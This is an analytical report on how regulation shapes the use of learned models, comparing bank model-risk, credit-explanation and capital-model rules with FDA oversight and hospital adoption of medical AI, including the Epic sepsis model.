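KPMG's *Model Risk Management* stresses in its summary for banks that supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. A bank therefore has more freedom to decide how to validate a learned model, but less certainty that its choice will satisfy an examiner after something goes wrong.

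The agencies now accept that, for some models, examining the underlying theory may be less practical than measuring which inputs drive the results or comparing the model with another. This change helps learned models in particular. A bank could therefore run its old formula alongside the new model and investigate the customers for whom the two give different results.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Unlike the exclusion in the draft Annex 22 for drug factories, this omission is not a ban, so a bank may use generative AI but has to work out its own controls. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

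### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers, an American lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Device makers have no such duty towards patients. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving the completed application, and it is not enough to say that the applicant did not reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

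With a traditional scorecard this is easy. Each factor earns a number of points, and the lender reports the factors on which the applicant lost the most. The commentary describes methods of this kind. In a learned model the effect of one factor can depend on another, so there may be no fixed number of points to report. Suppose a lender requires a score of 620, and its model gives these scores to four applicants who are otherwise identical:

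| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 650 |
| Uses most of the limit on her credit cards | 640 |
| Has a short credit history | 645 |
| Has both problems | 590 |

The last applicant scores 60 points below the first. If the lender removes one problem at a time, high card use accounts for 55 points and the short history for 50, a total of 105. A common alternative, the Shapley value, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be added. High card use lowers the score by 10 points if added first and 55 if added second, an average of 32.5. The short history lowers it by 5 or 50, an average of 27.5, and the two averages add up to 60.

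Both methods rank card use first in this example. With dozens of factors, the two methods can produce different lists, and changing the applicant used for comparison can also change the list. The lender has to choose a method and be able to defend it. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender cannot use its algorithm's complexity as an excuse. The law therefore permits a learned model, but a lender cannot lawfully use one to refuse an applicant if it cannot tell which factors counted against her.

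European law is moving in the same direction. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people may demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

### Capital models and the European Central Bank

The models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements face a much stricter check. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. A European bank can use standard weights from the regulations, or ask permission to calculate its own with internal models of how often borrowers default and how much the bank then loses. The European Central Bank (ECB) decides on these requests for the largest banks in the euro area.

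A bank has an interest in using a model that makes its loans look safe. For example, a €20 billion mortgage portfolio with an average risk weight of 20% counts as €4 billion, and the bank needs at least €320 million of capital for it. If a new model cut the average weight to 17%, the total would fall to €3.4 billion and the minimum capital by €48 million, even if no borrower had become more likely to repay.

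This is why banks also need permission for material changes to a model. Under the EU's 2014 rules, a change is material if it cuts the risk-weighted total for the loans the model covers by 15% or more, as this one does, or the total for the whole group's credit risk by 1.5%. Some changes of method are material whatever their size. Banks notify the supervisor of smaller changes, in some cases two months in advance. Retraining a machine-learning model every quarter could trigger the procedure repeatedly, which gives banks good reason to prefer models that rarely need changing.

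The ECB added machine learning to its guide on internal models in July 2025. It accepts machine learning in principle, but expects banks to be able to explain their models and to show that better performance justifies the added complexity.

### Why banks keep simpler models

The best evidence that these rules influence the choice of method comes from comparing uses within the same banks. In November 2021 the European Banking Authority, which writes much of the detail of EU banking rules, published a discussion paper on machine learning in capital models that cited a 2019 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association. In credit risk, the surveyed banks used machine learning mostly for lending decisions and pricing, and then for monitoring loans and collecting debts. They avoided it for capital requirements, stress tests and loss provisions, where they saw regulation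 as an obstacle because the models are harder to interpret and explain.

The same institutions had the skills and much of the same data for both kinds of work, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. But the survey is seven years old, it records what banks believed about the rules, and the association represents banks. Capital models also differ for reasons that have little to do with explainability. A simple formula suits them because a bank needs at least five years of data to estimate how often borrowers default and wants results that don't jump from one quarter to the next.

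Keeping a simple model can also make financial sense. Suppose a learned model would prevent 30 defaults in every 10,000 loans, each costing the bank €6,000. A bank that makes 10,000 such loans a year would save €180,000, but validating the model could easily cost that much. A bank that makes a million would save €18 million. Validation costs grow much more slowly than the number of loans, so large banks can afford methods that small ones can't.

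Banks can also benefit from machine learning without submitting it for approval. They can use a learned model to search for useful factors or to challenge the official model, then put what they find into a formula that a supervisor can follow.

### What each industry does differently from medicine

Certifiers in aviation expect developers to define a model's operating conditions in measurable terms, so other software can switch the model off outside them. Pilots must also qualify on each type of airliner they fly, while radiologists need no licence to use a particular X-ray program. When an airliner crashes, a public body investigates and publishes the causes, but no such body routinely investigates when a radiologist and an X-ray program both miss a collapsed lung.

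Banking puts more duties on the organisation that uses the model. A hospital that copied a large bank would list every model it runs, including those it bought, with an owner, a version and the date of the last check. Someone outside the department that chose an X-ray program would compare the program's flags with the final diagnoses and have the power to stop its use. American hospitals have no general duty to do this, and the comparison would cost them more than it costs banks.

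An American lender can start using a new credit model without a regulator's approval, but the maker of the X-ray program must first get FDA authorization. Device makers are expected to test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, whereas a bank usually tests its model on its own customers. There is no public list of credit models like the FDA's list of AI devices, so outsiders cannot count how many banks tested theirs properly.

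The EU's rules on capital models have no equivalent to the predetermined change control plan available to American medical device makers, so a bank needs the ECB's approval for each material change.

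## How much of the delay comes from the rules

Banks that keep machine learning out of their capital models cite regulation as a reason, and many people in medicine say the same about AI in general. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours less regulation, calls the FDA's guidance on software as a medical device one of the core rules holding back widespread use of AI. The claim combines two delays. A company needs time and money to get a product authorised, and hospitals then need time to buy it and start using it. The rules cause much of the first delay, but the second may have other causes.

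### What people name as the obstacle

In 2020 the Parenteral Drug Association, a professional body for makers of injectable medicines, polled people at a workshop on the main hurdle their organisation had met in using AI. *Getting Closer to AI Adoption in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Manzano, Ondrack and Henrici, reports the answers as lack of resources (38%), regulation (23%), validation (21%), budget (10%) and data (8%). Regulation and validation together make 44%, which gives some support to people who blame the rules. But only 87 people attended, about half of them from drug companies, and 80% of respondents had never tried to validate or evaluate the algorithms they used, so many were probably judging the difficulty of validation without having tried it. Manzano and Ondrack work for a company that sells AI services to drug makers.

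Later surveys asked other groups similar questions. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) asked large non-profit health systems in the United States to rank six barriers. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) summarises answers from governments, and *Artificial intelligence in rheumatology and paediatric rheumatology* summarises answers from an international group of clinicians.

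| Who answered | Number | Named regulation or legal uncertainty | Other leading obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the PDA workshop, 2020 | at most 87 | 23% | Lack of resources, 38% |
| US health systems, autumn 2024 | 43 | 40% | Immature AI tools, 77%; financial concerns, 47% |
| Rheumatology staff, 2025 | about 455 | 39% | Poor integration with existing systems, 36% |
| Governments in WHO's European region, 2025 | 50 | 86% | Financial constraints, 78% |

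The percentages differ partly because the questions differed. In the PDA poll each person apparently chose one of five answers, so random choices would have given regulation 20%. Poon and colleagues counted how many health systems ranked a barrier first or second out of six, so random rankings would have given each barrier 33%. Regulation was only slightly above chance in both. With 43 respondents, the 40% also has a margin of error of about 15 points. Governments could evidently name several barriers, which raises all the figures.

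"Legal uncertainty" can mean too little regulation rather than too much. Only 8% of the governments had standards for who is liable when medical AI causes harm, and WHO/Europe wants them to write such rules. American doctors have asked for more regulation too. In a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 47% ranked more oversight of AI devices first among five regulatory actions that would increase their trust. In the AMA's 2026 survey, clear rules on liability ranked highest, according to its *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*.

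In a 2024 survey on drug research, 52% of the 200 experts who responded called poor datasets the biggest barrier (Thomas, 2024). These experts work mostly in research and development, which GMP governs much less than manufacturing, so the result is weak evidence about factories. Shubina and colleagues interviewed specialists in regulated manufacturing, who complained about uncertainty over validation as well as scattered data.

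### Studies of cause and effect

Surveys show what people believe about the rules. To measure the rules' effects, researchers need to compare similar products that faced different rules or reached the regulator at different times.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first company to bring a new kind of device to the FDA with the company that followed it, using approvals from 1977 to 2007 for products such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants. The first company spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process, which implies roughly 28 months compared with 21. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

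Stern found that the technological novelty of a device had little to do with its approval time. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, which applies her ideas to medical software in Europe, explains that she separates uncertainty about the technology from uncertainty about what an application should contain. Her result suggests that uncertainty about the application is the main source of delay. If that also holds for machine learning models, clear guidance on what to submit would save time without lowering the standard of proof.

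Stern studied high-risk devices, but only 21 of the 1,614 AI authorisations that Alshahrani counted went through premarket approval, the route for such devices. First entrants do seem to wait longer with AI devices too, since De Novo reviews of these devices have taken a median of 130 days longer than 510(k) reviews. But Stern compared two companies that both had to satisfy the FDA, so we can't tell from her study how much faster either would have been under lighter rules.

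*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) comes closer to answering that. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower risk class, as it did with daily-wear soft contact lenses (class III to class II) and ventilator tubing (class II to class I). Rogers compared the devices before and after each move with similar types that the FDA had left alone or moved much later. If both groups followed parallel trends before the move and only the reclassified group's trend changed afterwards, the new rules are the likely cause. He found no sign that the groups had been diverging beforehand.

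| Outcome | Class III to class II (12 device types) | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in his preferred comparison |
| New companies entering | Up 600%, from about one per device type every ten years | Up 72% |
| Serious adverse events | A rise too small to distinguish from chance | A significant fall |

Prices of outpatient procedures that used the class I devices also fell, by 32%. This is good evidence that regulation holds back some innovation and that lighter rules do not always lead to more deaths.

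However, most AI devices can't benefit from the change that had the largest effects, because they are already in class II. Proposals such as exempting some radiology software from 510(k) review correspond to the right-hand column, where the effects are smaller and less certain. Rogers studied only established device types, and he found that easing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device fails, can raise the risk. Triage software for medical images has had its own FDA category since 2018, but each product is a separately trained model, so experience of how one fails is a weaker guide to the next than it is with ventilator tubing.

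The fall in adverse events may not be repeatable either. Rogers attributes it partly to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company that met the FDA's class II requirements had some protection against lawsuits, which it lost when its device moved to class I. Large companies, which had the most to lose, became more careful. That protection was already gone before a later round of deregulation, and he found no detectable change in safety.

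The evidence for Europe is thinner. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review published in November 2026, points out that until that year the claim that MDR delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. It describes a new economic model in which time spent in assessment shortens the period when a company can profit from a patent, because patents run from filing. The model predicts that three extra years of protection for class III devices would raise development effort by about 13%. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and most AI devices are in lower classes.

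All three studies are about inventing devices and bringing them to market, and none measured how many hospitals used them. A rule could keep half the potential products off the market and still make little difference to hospitals that aren't using the ones already on sale.

### Which tools hospitals use

If authorisation were the main obstacle to adoption, tools that don't need it should be more common in hospitals than tools that do. Poon and colleagues asked about 37 uses of AI, which allows a rough test. The table shows eight of those uses.

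| Use of AI | Needs FDA authorisation? | Deployed at least in part | Fully deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading medical images | Usually | 90% | 40% |
| Early detection of sepsis | In principle, but the FDA has not reviewed many such tools | 67% | 48% |
| Writing notes from doctors' conversations with patients | No | 60% | 14% |
| Coding treatments for billing | No | 45% | 24% |
| Planning the use of operating rooms | No | 33% | 14% |
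| Predicting missed appointments | No | 31% | 14% |
| Managing supplies | No | 15% | 5% |
| Forecasting cash | No | 8% | 3% |

Medical imaging is the most widely deployed use of AI in hospitals, and it is also the use that the FDA regulates most closely. Hospitals have been slower to adopt AI for managing supplies and cash, where no medical regulator is involved. The comparison is imperfect, because companies have sold AI for medical images since the 1990s, and a health system counted as having deployed it even if it ran only one program in one department. Some new scanners also come with AI built in, so hospitals may get it without choosing it.

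AI note-taking is the best example for people who blame the rules for the delay. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, it was the only one of 37 uses that every health system in the survey had at least started to develop or test. It continued to spread. The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* reports that over 80% of the 1,692 doctors the AMA surveyed in January 2026 used AI in their work, twice the share in 2023. The AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* shows that documentation and summaries were the most common uses.

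Freedom from FDA review almost certainly helped note-taking tools spread, because companies could release a product and improve it every few weeks. But it can't be the whole explanation. Programs that summarise a patient's chart use the same kind of language model and generally don't need authorisation either, yet only 7% of the health systems had deployed one for hospital inpatients. Note-taking tools addressed a high priority for hospitals, as 72% of the systems Poon and colleagues surveyed put reducing the burden on caregivers among their top two goals for AI. Notes are also easier to check, because the doctor was present for the conversation and can correct the draft from memory, whereas checking a summary of a long chart means reading the chart.

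The health systems were also happier with AI for clinical documentation. Among those that had started using it, 53% reported a high degree of success, compared with 19% for AI in diagnosis. The FDA had authorized the diagnostic products and most hospitals had installed some, but few thought they worked very well.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, released a program in 2018 that predicts sepsis from a patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals installed it without waiting for the FDA to review it. An outside evaluation in 2021 found that the program missed 67% of sepsis cases, that only 12% of its alerts were correct, and that its area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance (*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*). Tests elsewhere found areas under the curve from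 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help much.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital system trains it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts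 were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

The results still varied widely between hospitals. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The 60% figure also leaves out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases there.

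*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to clinicians. At one threshold it caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about nine flagged patients to find one case. It would have flagged about 21% of all patients. In the 2021 evaluation, the old version flagged 18% and caught 33% of cases. The hospitals and patients differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the new version finds many more cases for a similar number of alerts. Under the definition of sepsis that Medicare uses for hospital quality reports, only 7% of the new version's flags were correct. Neither study tested whether patients did better.

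By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to the new version, but more than 100 were still using the old one, nearly three years after its replacement came out. The FDA was not holding up the change. The delay more likely comes from the work of retraining and checking the model at each site, which smaller hospitals may not have the staff to do.

The first version spread quickly because nobody had to prove that it worked before hospitals started using it. Tests at several independent hospitals, which the FDA now suggests for AI devices, would probably have exposed its weakness before it reached hundreds of hospitals. Review would have delayed the product, but the delay would have been worthwhile in this case.

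### Payment, integration and trust

Health systems surveyed by Poon and colleagues cited financial concerns more often than regulation, and for many products the finances are poor. Suppose the X-ray program costs $40,000 a year at a hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays annually. Huang and colleagues found an urgent, unexpected collapsed lung in about one radiograph in 3,000, so the hospital would see about seven a year. If the program flagged six of them, each useful flag would cost about $6,700, and sometimes the radiologist would have opened the image soon enough anyway. If lighter regulation let the company cut its price by a quarter, each useful flag would still cost $5,000.

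Unless an insurer pays extra for the flag, the hospital has to pay for it from its own budget. *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care* reports a survey of 61 clinicians in which 41% named cost as a barrier and 39% named unclear reimbursement. Half of the governments in Europe have chosen priority areas for AI in health, but only a quarter have set aside money for them.

Integrating the software with hospital systems causes delays that are separate from the rules. The X-ray program has to receive images from the hospital's archive and reorder the radiologists' reading list, and each hospital's software is set up differently. Among surgeons surveyed in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, poor integration was the obstacle that most respondents chose (*Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*). Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* (2026)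 describes a 2026 survey of more than 60 senior technology managers in the United States, in which 74% said that dependence on their record-system supplier was holding back their plans. Qventus, which ran the survey, sells AI to hospitals and competes with those suppliers, so it has an interest in that answer, but the complaint is plausible.

Managers and clinicians disagree about how much staff resistance matters. Only 17% of the health systems ranked low use by clinicians among their top two barriers. In the survey of 61 clinicians, 75% named colleagues' reluctance to change how they work as a barrier, and 67% named doubts about the evidence. Clinicians probably know better than managers why they ignore an alert, but the sample is very small. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of doctors called robust proof of safety and effectiveness critical for wider adoption.

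These causes aren't fully separate from regulation. A company that has to wait months for permission to release a better model will sell an immature tool for longer, so the rules may explain part of the 77% who complained of immature tools. But a good FDA review also produces the evidence that doctors want. Rogers notes that defenders of regulation have long argued that review builds demand for new products as well as restricting their supply. Without review, hospitals could have more products to choose from but less reason to trust them.

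### Whether compliance costs favour large firms

Even if regulation has a modest effect on the total use of AI, it could affect which companies sell it. *Beyond the Algorithm*, written by a health-care lawyer and an investment adviser for the competition-policy journal CPI, argues that the FDA's growing demands will concentrate the market in a few large companies. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over many customers. The article cites estimates that a digital health start-up needs more than $500,000 for regulatory and security work if its product requires FDA clearance.

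To recover $500,000 over five years, a company with ten hospital customers would need $10,000 a year from each, while one with 500 would need $200. Rogers cites an older survey of 204 mostly young device companies that put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) device to market at $24 million. At that cost, the small company would need $480,000 a year from each hospital and the large one $9,600. The two estimates probably include different costs. A start-up could survive spending $500,000, but a cost of $24 million would keep out almost any company without major investors.

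Another part of the argument is that hospitals prefer suppliers that look likely to stay in good standing with regulators for years, and that large suppliers look safer. A December 2025 survey that CPI cites found that 84% of responding health organisations had a committee to oversee AI, which gives every supplier more questions to answer. In 2024, 96% of large hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 59% of small ones.

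The best evidence for the argument comes from Rogers, who found that small and inexperienced companies increased their innovation most when the FDA eased its rules. If the rules had burdened all companies equally, large companies should have increased theirs as much.

The authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices are spread across many manufacturers. Alshahrani grouped the 1,614 authorisations by manufacturer and found 559 companies or corporate groups, of which 277 first appeared in 2023 or later. The ten largest held 28% of the authorisations. Alshahrani also calculated a score of 133.5 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000.

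The exception is AI inside scanners and other imaging machines, where seven manufacturers, including GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, held 72% of the authorisations. Those companies led the scanner market long before they added AI, so FDA rules on learned models can't be the main reason for their large share.

A low score on the list doesn't prove that the market is competitive, because the index counts authorisations, not sales. If each has one cleared product, a start-up with two customers counts for as much as an established company whose product is in a thousand hospitals. The list also omits companies that gave up before applying, which are the ones the argument is mainly about. The figures do rule out the strong claim that only large firms can get through the FDA.

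A company's size may matter more after authorisation than in obtaining it. Epic supplies the record system in more than 40% of American acute-care hospitals, and it could offer its sepsis model to all of them as a feature of software they already had. A rival with a more accurate model would have had to negotiate a contract, connect to the record system and pass the hospital's own checks at every site. Ending FDA review for such tools would remove one cost for the rival, but Epic would keep this advantage.
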